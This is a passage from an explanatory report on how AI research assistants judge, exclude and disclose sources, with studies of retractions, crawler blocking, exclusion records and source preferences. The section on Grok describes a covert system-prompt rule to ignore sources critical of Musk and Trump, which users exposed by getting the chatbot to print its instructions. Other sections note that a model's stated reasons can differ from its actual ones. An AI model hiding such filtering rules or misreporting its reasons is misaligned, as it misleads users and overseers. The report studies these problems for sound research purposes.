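A model has to identify a paper as retracted before it can exclude it on those grounds. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers, so asking a second model would have helped little. When a model did report a retraction, its explanation was often wrong.

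The models rarely made the opposite error. Given the full texts of articles from a set of 34,070 in good standing, they wrongly reported 55 retractions, about 0.1% of their usable answers. They don't seem to have been looking for flaws in the research, because when Thelwall asked them directly whether articles contained clear errors in method, they answered yes for most articles in every journal he tried, and Gemma 3 did so for nearly all of them. An assistant therefore can't identify retracted papers by asking a model to find mistakes.

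These models had no web access, so the results show only that an assistant shouldn't rely on memory. Three retracted papers in the larger set had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the models identified them in eight of nine attempts when given the full text. An assistant can look for that marker, but should also check the journal's page or a database of retractions, because copies elsewhere may predate the notice. Even after these checks, the model may repeat a retracted finding from its training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small open model that confidently repeated invalidated science.

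Once the assistant knows that a paper has been retracted, it should give the paper no weight as evidence for its finding, which means multiplying the odds by 1. A retraction doesn't show that the opposite is true, so the assistant shouldn't treat page 2 as evidence against the supplement. If the investigators invented their data, the assistant should also trust their other papers less. If the journal withdrew the paper because the same results had already appeared elsewhere, the earlier publication may still be good evidence.

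The paper still belongs in a history of the question. A user who asks why so many people believe in the supplement, or who remembers the headlines and wonders what changed, needs to hear about page 2. An assistant that deleted page 2 altogether couldn't explain pages 3 to 7, so it should exclude a document only from particular uses.

### Pages an assistant cannot open

Publishers also exclude pages by asking AI crawlers to stay away, and reputable news sites do this far more often than misinformation sites (60.0% against 9.1%). Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also found that the reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one. By May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites and fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites asked ChatGPT-User to stay away. OpenAI uses that crawler to open pages at a user's request, so the gap affects live answers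 as well as training data.

If those rates applied to the 1,000 pages above, a crawler that obeyed the access restrictions would lose 405 of the 900 good pages and at most 5 of the 100 unreliable ones. The unreliable share of the remaining pages would rise from 10% to about 16%.

The real effect may be smaller, because some sites block crawlers at the server without listing them in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites appeared to block them. When they used another name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

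Paywalls have a similar effect in research. A journal may charge for the full report of the registered trial and show only its abstract for free, while the seller's blog is free to read. Licensing deals also give one company's assistant access to publishers that another's can't read. OpenAI, for example, signed agreements with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024. Such deals can give an assistant better sources, but they depend on price and bargaining, and small local papers have little bargaining power.

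An assistant should keep pages it couldn't open separate from pages it rejected. Figalová and colleagues couldn't get the full text of 63 of the 922 records they wanted, and they classed those studies' eligibility as unknown. An assistant can do the same, then look for a free manuscript, the trial's entry on a public register or a summary by a health agency. If the missing page could change the answer, the assistant should tell the user.

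### A procedure for the ten pages

An assistant could decide what to do with each page in this order:

1. If the page contains instructions aimed at AI systems, strip them out or don't load it.
2. If it doesn't bear on the question, leave it unread, without marking down its publisher.
3. If it won't open, look for another version and otherwise record it as unread.
4. If it only repeats another page, group the two and count them once.
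5. If the evidence behind a claim has been withdrawn, or the source would have made the claim whether or not it was true, give the claim no weight.
6. Discount whatever remains according to the source's reliability on that kind of claim.
7. Put the excluded pages back at plausible weights. If the answer changes, check the reasons for excluding them.

Here is the result for the supplement.

| Page | As evidence that the supplement lowers blood pressure | Other uses |
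|---|---|---|
| 1. Registered trial | Keep, at high weight | Side effects during the trial |
| 2. Retracted trial | Exclude | History of the claim |
| 3. Press release | Exclude, because it rests on page 2 | How the claim spread |
| 4–7. News articles | Exclude, unless a reporter found separate evidence | How the claim spread |
| 8. Government health page | Keep, but don't count page 1 twice if the agency relied on it | Official advice |
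| 9. Patient forum | Discount heavily | Possible side effects, such as dizziness |
| 10. Seller's blog | Exclude | Price and listed ingredients |

If the registered trial is 90% reliable and the starting odds are even, the probability that the supplement works is 10%. The agency's finding of "insufficient" doesn't support either conclusion. If the assistant puts back the seller and counts the forum in full, treating both as favourable and right 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 20%, so its treatment of those two pages makes little difference. If it instead puts back the older trial at the same 90% reliability as the newer one, the probability rises to 50%. The assistant should spend its remaining effort on the retraction, reading the journal's own notice to find out why it withdrew the paper.

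## Telling users what was left out and letting them change it

In the supplement example, the assistant excluded seven of its ten pages from the evidence. A user who reads only that the supplement probably doesn't work can't know about the exclusion or object to it. The assistant could tell the user four different things.

| What the user could learn | In the supplement example |
|---|---|
| Which sources the assistant used | The registered trial, the health agency's page and, for side effects, the forum |
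| Which sources it found but didn't use | The retracted trial, the press release, four news articles and the seller's blog |
| Which rules did the filtering | For example, "A retracted paper doesn't count as evidence" |
| Which sources it could never have found | Journals behind paywalls, sites that block its crawler, pages in languages it didn't search |

### What current products show

Most products show the sources they used. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a finished report has links, a "sources used" section and an activity history. The history may reveal some pages that the assistant passed over, but OpenAI doesn't promise to list them or give reasons. For ordinary searches, OpenAI describes a Sources button that shows "cited sources and other relevant links", but it's unclear whether the other links contributed to the answer. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini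 Apps* explains how to choose sources and edit the research plan, but doesn't mention a list of unused sources.

Google's AI summaries list slightly more sources beside the text than they cite in it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the side panel listed 7.2 pages on average and the text cited 5.8 of them. Many users see fewer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2025 Google highlighted up to three sources on a computer, and on a phone it sometimes showed none until the user tapped "Show more". Whether an answer has any citations can also depend on the subject. Aral and colleagues found them in 92% of Google's AI answers to most queries but in only 50% of its answers about Covid.

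Software developers can get more information about an assistant's sources than ordinary users can. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, an independent test, shows that OpenAI's programming interface can return every web address the model consulted as well as those it cited. It is therefore technically easy to provide a list of unused sources, at least for pages the assistant reached.

Few products reveal their filtering rules in any detail. One exception is NewsGuard's chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses only news sources that the company rates as generally reliable and discloses this to users. ChatGPT does not even show users which search service it is using. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes a test in which Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each. ChatGPT's cited sources changed when it switched between services,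 but only internal labels revealed the switch. Search Engine Land reported that, in a later test, pressing the "Think" button also changed which part of the web ChatGPT searched.

OpenAI discloses one reason why ChatGPT might never find a page, but it does so in advice to publishers. *Publishers and Developers* tells them not to block OpenAI's search crawler if they want ChatGPT to summarize their pages. If a site does block the crawler, OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, may still show the page's title and a link, so a link there doesn't always mean that ChatGPT has read the page.

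### The PRISMA flow diagram

Systematic reviewers already have a standard way to report what they left out. The PRISMA 2020 reporting guideline includes a flow diagram where reviewers fill in how many records they found in their searches, how many duplicates they removed, how many records they screened and excluded, and how many full texts they couldn't get. They also report how many they rejected after reading, broken down by reason. The numbers have to add up, so a reader can see where most of the records went.

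The same diagram for the supplement would look like this.

| Stage | Pages |
|---|---|
| Found by the searches | 10 |
| Grouped as repeats of another page | 5 (pages 3–7) |
| Assessed separately | 5 |
| Excluded as evidence | 2 (one retracted, one written by the seller) |
| Kept as evidence | 3 (one of them, the forum, at very low weight) |

Asta, a research assistant from the nonprofit Ai2, already produces some of these counts. For one query, *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) lists 252 passages, 24 relevant papers and 9 cited papers. For another, Asta counted 30 papers as relevant but cited 42. In half of the queries, it cited more papers than it had counted as relevant, so it must have added some papers while writing the report. A PRISMA diagram would have to show where those papers came from.

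An assistant needs to keep these counts as it works, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a literature review on academic ebook collections, has no PRISMA diagram because the reviewers kept no counts by stage. But they recorded whether they had read each source in full, read only its abstract or seen it mentioned elsewhere, and limited their claims accordingly. An assistant could usefully record this too, since some agents write whole reports from search excerpts.

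### An exclusion record for the ten pages

An *exclusion record* is a list, open to the user, of what the assistant found but didn't use, with the reason for each decision. Most users won't want the whole list, so the answer itself needs only a short form:

> I did not count one retracted trial, five pages that repeat its result, or the seller's blog as evidence. If the retracted trial were sound, the chance that the supplement works would rise from about 10% to 50%. You can view the full record.

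The full form covers all ten pages, so the user can compare what the assistant kept with what it dropped. The last column shows how the 10% estimate would change if the assistant reversed that one decision.

| Page | Decision | Reason | Estimate if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registered trial | Used, at high weight | The investigators measured the effect themselves and registered their plan in advance | 50% |
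| 2. Retracted trial | Excluded as evidence, used for history | The journal withdrew it | 50% |
| 3–7. Press release and news articles | Excluded as evidence, used for history | They add no evidence to page 2 | 21% as one report, 88% as five independent ones |
| 8. Government health page | Used for official advice | The agency finds the evidence insufficient | 10% |
| 9. Patient forum | Heavily discounted, used for possible side effects | Patients can notice dizziness but can't establish its cause | 14% if its reports were favourable |
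| 10. Seller's blog | Excluded as evidence, used for price and ingredients | The seller would make the claim whether or not it was true | 14% |

The percentages use the same rough reliability estimates as before. An assistant without such estimates could write "no change", "weaker" or "reversed" instead. For page 2, the record should also link to the journal's notice, so that the user can see why the journal withdrew the paper.

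Below the table, the assistant can give its search terms, the date of the search, the languages it searched and any pages it couldn't open, much as reviewers name the databases they searched. It can't list pages it never found, but these details help the user interpret a statement such as "No trial has tested this supplement in people over 60". The assistant may have written that only because it couldn't reach the journal that published such a trial.

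### The hidden instruction in Grok

In February 2025, a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, who spread the most disinformation on X, and told it to print its instructions. According to eWeek, many of these were not in the user's question, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots of this instruction to a user known as Wyatt Walls, who also briefly got Grok to criticize both men despite it.

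Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the instruction was real. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved. The Decoder (2025) quotes him calling the change "obviously not in line with our values". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, because the company had left its prompts open to inspection.

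Openness helped here, since users found the rule within about a week of Grok 3's release, but they had to ask about Grok's instructions. Someone who saw only the answer could have checked that every linked page supported the text and still not known that Grok had ignored the pages critical of Musk. A record of excluded sources could have revealed the pattern by listing the same odd reason for one article after another.

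The rule also selected sources by their conclusions, so it fails the test of whether someone could have stated it before knowing what the sources found. One employee could apparently impose it on every user. The rule was easy to discover because it was a sentence that Grok could print, but there would have been no such sentence if xAI had trained the same preference into the model.

A published rule can still be a bad one, but users who know about it can at least argue with it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 users objected to a new instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The rule protected nobody by name, but it could have led Grok to give less weight to a great deal of sound reporting.

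### How people respond to citations and labels

Disclosure only helps if people use it well, and the evidence on citations suggests they often don't. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

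Chapekis and colleagues at Pew found that people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. That figure may be slightly too low, because it covers only the first three links in each summary. In a later analysis of the same data, the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, and still found that people clicked on fewer search results when a summary appeared.

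Citations can raise trust without anyone checking them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the experiment that Aral and colleagues describe in *The Rise of AI Search*. In it, 4,927 American participants saw search results on nine questions about subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw AI answers from Google without references, while others saw them with references that were valid or with references that were broken or invented. The participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

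References raised trust, and their validity made no difference. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, so it may depend on the subject. Highlighting passages to show how certain the AI was about them lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting indicated high certainty. Google's general explanation of how its AI search works had no effect on average. A standard notice about filtering might have equally little effect, although Google's text described the technology rather than the sources behind a particular answer.

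Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, similarly found that citations chosen at random raised trust. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have made them more sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to check.

Labels can mislead in the same way. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the label affected their judgement about as much as the truth did. Both differences were small. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type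 of label no longer affected their trust.

Some explanations do seem to help users judge answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. People chose the better answer more often when they had an explanation of its sources, its factual basis or how much of the relevant information it covered. Clear writing and prior knowledge also influenced their choices. Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees preferred sources that opened within the conversation and showed the exact passage behind a claim. This format would also suit a record of excluded sources.

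None of these experiments tested a list of rejected sources. Li and Aral's result suggests that a long, neat list could raise trust simply by looking thorough. Developers testing such a list should therefore measure whether it helps users recognize wrong answers, since higher trust alone could be a bad result.

### How NewsGuard's labels reach users

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension now shows reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, such as 15 out of 100 for the Russian state news agency TASS. People must install the extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free two-week trial, so most people who use these chatbots will never see the scores. The scores appear only after the chatbot has chosen its sources and written its answer, and they give no information about pages it left out.

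NewsGuard has also measured how rarely chatbots provide such information themselves. Its analysts asked seven chatbots election questions and examined 168 answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The analysts built their questions around twelve of these sites, so the rate for ordinary questions may be much lower. NewsGuard also sells a remedy for the problem it reported. Still, the missing information was useful, and a chatbot could easily have put "funded by a political group" next to the link.

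### Letting users change the sources

Users can already control sources in three main ways.

| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Searches only the chosen sources | A list of sites in ChatGPT's deep research, or uploaded files in Gemini with Google Search switched off |
| Block | Removes chosen sources and searches the rest | A list of blocked domains in OpenAI's programming interface |
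| Prefer | Gives chosen sources more weight but still searches the rest | ChatGPT's option to prioritize sites while allowing a full web search |

Restricting a search to chosen sites works well when a user wants to know what a regulator's website says about a supplement. It is risky for finding out whether the supplement works, because the user may not know which site has the best trial. Preferring the chosen sites is usually a better default, since good pages from other sites can still appear.

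A control may also fail without the user noticing. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked websites still appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests of OpenAI's interface. This is one person's report, and it doesn't show whether those websites affected any answers. But the developer found the problem only because the interface listed every source the model consulted. Someone using a product that listed only cited sources might have missed it.

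OpenAI and Google let users edit the research plan before the search begins, and ChatGPT users can also change the sources while the search runs. Many objections will arise only when a user sees what the assistant excluded. An exclusion record could therefore have a button beside each decision that reverses it and updates the answer. A user who trusts the forum could count it in full and see the estimate rise from 10% to 14%. Users are entitled to choose how much weight a source gets, so they could even put back the retracted trial, but the answer should still say that the journal retracted it.

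The assistant should also show any active settings beside the answer, because someone who restricted searches to three sites last month may have forgotten.

### Objections to disclosure

The 40-word short form above adds little to a long report, but it is more than half the length of a typical AI summary from Google. In a summary that short, "The main favourable trial was retracted" would be enough. In a longer search, the assistant may reject most of its results as irrelevant. The full record can give a single count for those and list individually only the pages the assistant rejected because it didn't trust them. The short form can mention only the exclusions that would change the answer.

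Disclosure can also help manipulators. If the record explains that page 10 was excluded because the seller wrote it, the seller can publish the same text under another name. People who want chatbots to cite their websites already study clues about how chatbots choose sources. According to the blog post *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, the data behind ChatGPT's answers once named the service that supplied each search result. Those labels later disappeared, though a list of runner-up websites remained.

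Disclosing some rules does more harm than disclosing others. Telling a seller that the assistant looks for registered trials mostly encourages the seller to run one. But if the people running a network of fake sites learn which shared phrases exposed it, they can remove them. A developer could publish the first kind of rule in full. For the second kind, it could tell users only that the page appeared to belong to a coordinated network, and outside auditors could check the details. Secrecy gives limited protection, because a manipulator can publish several versions of a page and see which ones the assistant cites.

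Listing rejected sources also gives them some publicity. A user who had never heard of the seller's blog might follow the link and buy the capsules. The assistant can reduce this risk by putting the reason for rejection before the name, leaving out the sales claim and not making the address clickable. Omitting the older trial could be worse for a user who has already seen headlines about it, because the assistant would appear to have missed it.

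The hardest problem is that a model's stated reasons for choosing sources may not be the real ones. Its description of which sources it prefers can differ from how it chooses them, and a reason it writes afterwards may be only a plausible guess. Logs can also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the citations in GPT-4o's answers led to addresses missing from its search logs. Either the logs left out pages the model had visited, or the model reproduced the addresses from its training data.

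Ordinary software should therefore write as much of the record as possible while the search is running, including each query, result, opened page and automatic exclusion. Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard log of this kind for all providers, so that outsiders can compare what each system read with what it cited. A log can show that a model dropped a page, but not why. To test a stated reason, a developer can remove the feature it cites and run the same question again. For example, they could give the assistant an invented trial report with a retraction notice, then the same report without one. If the assistant leaves out both versions, the retraction wasn't the deciding reason, and the record shouldn't present it as one.

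## Which sources models favour, and how training and instructions change it

*Source preference* is a model's tendency to favour a claim because of the source attached to it. Researchers test for it by repeating a question with the same claim but a different source name and checking whether the model's choice changes.

An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), tested how models respond to a source's text without its publisher's name. The researchers gave several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with one web passage arguing yes and another arguing no, and the researchers counted how often the model's answer matched each passage. Models agreed with a passage considerably more often when the researchers added a line at the top stating that it was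 about the question. Scientific references and other features that people find convincing tended to have no effect or a negative one. The models didn't see web addresses or publication dates, so these results only concern how a text is written, and the publisher's name could still have made a difference.

### A ranking of invented sources

Schuster and colleagues tested how source names affect 13 open-weight (downloadable) models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They invented the facts and the sources so that the models couldn't recall the right answer or a newspaper's political reputation. In each of the 7,440 conflicts, two tables about the same fictional person, place or thing differed in one detail, such as a woman's nationality. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505.

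The model had to choose between two answers, A and B. The researchers first recorded the probability it gave to A when neither table had a source. They then attributed table A to source x and table B to source y, and measured the change:

source preference = P(A | A comes from x, B comes from y) − P(A | no sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from an agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to choose A regardless of its source. The researchers showed each conflict in both orders, because the order of the answers also affects which one models choose, and averaged the results over all the conflicts.

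All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

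Only the source could settle these conflicts, so a model could reasonably have declined to answer. When allowed to decline, most models still usually picked an answer, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before.

Favouring an institution is often a sensible default, but this ranking is worryingly easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against a rival table from social media in three ways.

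| How the rival table appeared | Average change in preference | What models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Once, naming both users | 6.2 points | The agency |
| Twice, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded strongly to a second copy from the same user, which adds no new evidence, and only slightly to a second user, who might add some.

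The effect isn't universal, since most of the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gave exact repetitions less weight. Schuster and colleagues also made their models answer immediately, whereas current assistants usually reason first.

### Real journals, outlets and shops

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models two news stories with the same meaning, attributed them to different real outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and with products from online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another.

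The preferences often varied sensibly with the subject. Papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of the time when they were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. A single ranking of journals couldn't produce that pattern. But for papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above WMT, a specialist conference on machine translation.

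It is easier to show that a model's preferences are inconsistent than that they are wrong, because people disagree about which outlets deserve trust. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Models also often responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, although both give the same information. Khan and colleagues warn that a manipulator could exploit such inconsistency by imitating a trusted outlet's name.

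Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to find out which ones it favours. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini directly, it seemed to favour sources with fewer followers on X, but when it chose between articles, it favoured those from sources with more followers. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the actual one but was stronger, and in 38 it had the opposite direction.

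Khan and colleagues also took articles on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, the model chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The outlets' names had a large effect on these choices. When the researchers swapped the names, models chose right-leaning articles that carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Someone who saw only the original choices could have mistaken the effect of the names for a preference for left-leaning arguments.

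### Agents that search for themselves

An agent on the web seldom has to choose between identical articles, although they make a clean experiment. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models as agents that ran their own searches and chose from up to ten real results at a time. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers.

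To separate the effect of the source from that of the item, the researchers had a judge model assess which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing where the item came from. They then compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. A source's score is how many percentage points more often an agent would select its items than those of an average source.

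Every agent favoured some sources and avoided others in all three areas. Among the four most frequent sources in each area, the median score was +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 agents favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one.

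| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the agent selected the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

Some of this gap could come from real differences that the judge missed. The researchers therefore swapped the sources on pairs of equally suitable items without changing the titles or content. Showing a favoured source instead of an avoided one raised an item's selection rate by 19 to 65 points for products and by 9 to 21 points for scholarly papers. For accommodation the increase was 3 to 24 points, and it wasn't statistically significant for every model.

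Hiding source names and addresses throughout the search results had a smaller effect, lowering the scores of favoured sources by about 6 points and raising those of avoided sources by about as much. Other differences between the items therefore probably account for much of the preference in ordinary searches.

Missing information seems to be one cause. When a product page omitted the price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the favoured shop's share of selections by 3 to 28 points across five models. A research assistant might similarly assume that a trial in a famous journal had many participants. It could avoid this by checking the number in the report.

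### What instructions can change

Developers can change which sources a model favours with instructions, credibility labels or further training. Each method may teach the model to judge sources, or only to follow someone's ranking of them. A model that judges sources and one that follows a ranking will give the same answers until the ranking is wrong, for example when it rates a retracted trial highly because a respected journal published it.

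Instructions are the cheapest to try, but their results depend heavily on what they ask for.

| Researchers | Instruction to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Don't favour any news source | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference |
| Khan and colleagues | Prioritize price when choosing an Amazon seller | GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48% |
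| Schuster and colleagues | Assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition | A smaller repetition effect, but usually not small enough to restore the original ranking |
| Song and colleagues | A shop's web address has no relation to a product's price | Almost no change |
| Song and colleagues | The avoided shop usually sells cheap products | The favoured shop's share of selections fell by 7 to 23 points |

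Models seem to follow instructions to look for something more readily than instructions to ignore something. The last instruction in the table worked in all five models, but only by replacing one assumption with another. The new assumption may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which shop the model avoids. The models are obeying the instruction, so the same method would work equally well for a developer who wanted to promote one shop.

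Anthropic gave its research agents a more useful kind of instruction by adding rules of thumb about source quality to their prompts. According to the company's June 2025 account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, human testers had noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which publish large numbers of pages designed to rank well in search results. The agents passed over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic reported that the added rules helped.

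This is a developer's report about its own product, not a controlled experiment. The sources the agents had wrongly passed over included personal blogs. Ranking sources by institution would not have fixed that part of the problem, because it would put every blog near the bottom. The agents needed a way to distinguish blogs written by specialists from blogs written by sellers.

### Credibility labels in the input

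A developer can also have another system judge the documents and give the model only the verdicts. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labelled each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility. They found that existing models made limited use of such labels, so they trained models to use them:

1. They took questions with known answers, retrieved documents for each, and labelled the documents, or single sentences in them, by how closely they matched the question.
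2. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account.
3. They trained smaller models to produce these explanations from the question and the labelled documents alone.

In the tests, the labels could also depend on a document's age and source. The researchers first lowered the relevance grade of old documents, then took the lower of two grades:

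credibility = min(relevance adjusted for age, reliability of the source)

A new and highly relevant page from an unreliable source therefore gets a "low". Here are the results for Mistral 7B on three of the seven sets of questions.

| Questions | No labels | Labels without training | Labels with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need facts from several documents, among many distracting ones | 28.8% | 27.4% | 50.2% |
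| Mostly irrelevant or outdated documents | 59.8% | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Three-quarters of the news articles are fake | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

The labels don't account for all of the improvement. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on much the same questions without labels or explanations, and its score on the first set rose from 28.0% to 32.4%, compared with 50.9% after training with both. This suggests that practice on the questions alone explains only a small part of the gain, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanations.

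On another set of questions, replacing the automatic labels with perfect ones raised a trained model's score from 34.0% to 62.6%. The perfect labels were "high" for passages that supported the right answer and "low" for everything else, so they largely revealed the right answer.

Keeping doubtful documents and labelling them usually worked better than discarding them. When the researchers removed every document with a low label, the untrained Mistral model scored 80.0% on the questions with outdated documents, close to the trained model's 83.5%. It scored only 22.3% on the questions with fake news, possibly because a low label could also mean low relevance, so the filter may sometimes have removed the real article.

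During training, a label meant only that a document was relevant. In the tests it could also reflect age and reliability, and the trained models still benefited from it. They seem to have learned to follow the label whatever it stood for. So when a journal retracts a trial, the developer can change the trial's label the same day without retraining the model.

Following the labels this closely is a weakness if the labels are bad. Pan and colleagues suggest personalizing answers by giving high credibility to documents that match a user's interests or profile. If an assistant did this for someone who already believed in the supplement, the seller's blog could get a higher credibility label than the registered trial, and the model would have no training in questioning that label.

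### Training on comparisons

Schuster and colleagues used training to correct one specific error, the effect of repetition. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and left one of them, the teacher, unchanged. They then trained the other, the student, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. The training minimized this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

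D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term penalises changes to the student's ordinary preferences, and the second trains the student to disregard the extra copy.

Before training, repeating an unsourced claim changed the model's preference for a government agency by 45.9 points. Training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut this effect by 79.2%, to about 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the repeated claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points. The training examples contained only newspapers and private individuals, so the learning carried over to other types of source.

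The student model inherits the teacher's ranking of sources, good or bad, so this method doesn't teach it which sources to believe. It does teach the student that a second copy adds no evidence, which is part of good judgement. But the student may also learn to disregard real corroboration, such as the same result from two independent laboratories.

Training can also create a source preference by accident. Song and colleagues trained three models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to teach a model to favour one over the other. The favoured response always selected the product that better met the request, and the researchers varied only how often that product came from a particular invented shop. When the shop supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later selected the shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when two products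 were equally good. The models had learned to treat the shop's name as a sign of quality, although the training never rewarded the name itself.

The researchers then used the same method to reduce the models' preference for a real shop, Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon's product in 54% to 63% of pairs where both products were equally good. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, that share fell to between 50% and 52%.

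Balanced training makes sense when the page contains everything needed to compare two products. It is less suitable for a claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure, because neither the user nor the assistant can repeat the trial, and the source's past accuracy is useful evidence. A research assistant trained on examples in which careful and careless publishers were right equally often would learn to ignore that evidence. Examples that reflected publishers' real records would teach it to use the evidence, but could also teach it to rely on the publisher's name instead of reading the report. A mixture might work better, with some examples in which a usually reliable source is wrong and the text shows why.

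### Rewarding the way an agent handles conflicts

Developers often train search agents by rewarding right answers, so an agent gets the same reward for a right answer whether it cites three copies of one press release or two independent trials. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of false corroboration in a third of the Yuanbao answers they examined. They built a reward model that grades the use of evidence instead. A reward model scores answers during training so that the agent learns to produce higher-scoring ones. Theirs checks an answer in six steps and stops at the first failure.

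| Step | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a relevant document for its main claim |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim |
| 3 | Include at least two sources with separate origins |
| 4 | Recognize any substantial conflict among the retrieved documents |
| 5 | Attribute each side of a conflict to its sources or, if there is no conflict, summarize the agreement accurately |
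| 6 | Weigh the conflicting sources by authority, recency and consistency, or explain why the evidence can't settle the matter |

The grade is the number of the failed step, or 7 if the answer passes every step that applies. The agent's reward is (grade − 1)/6, so an answer that fails to recognize a conflict earns 0.5.

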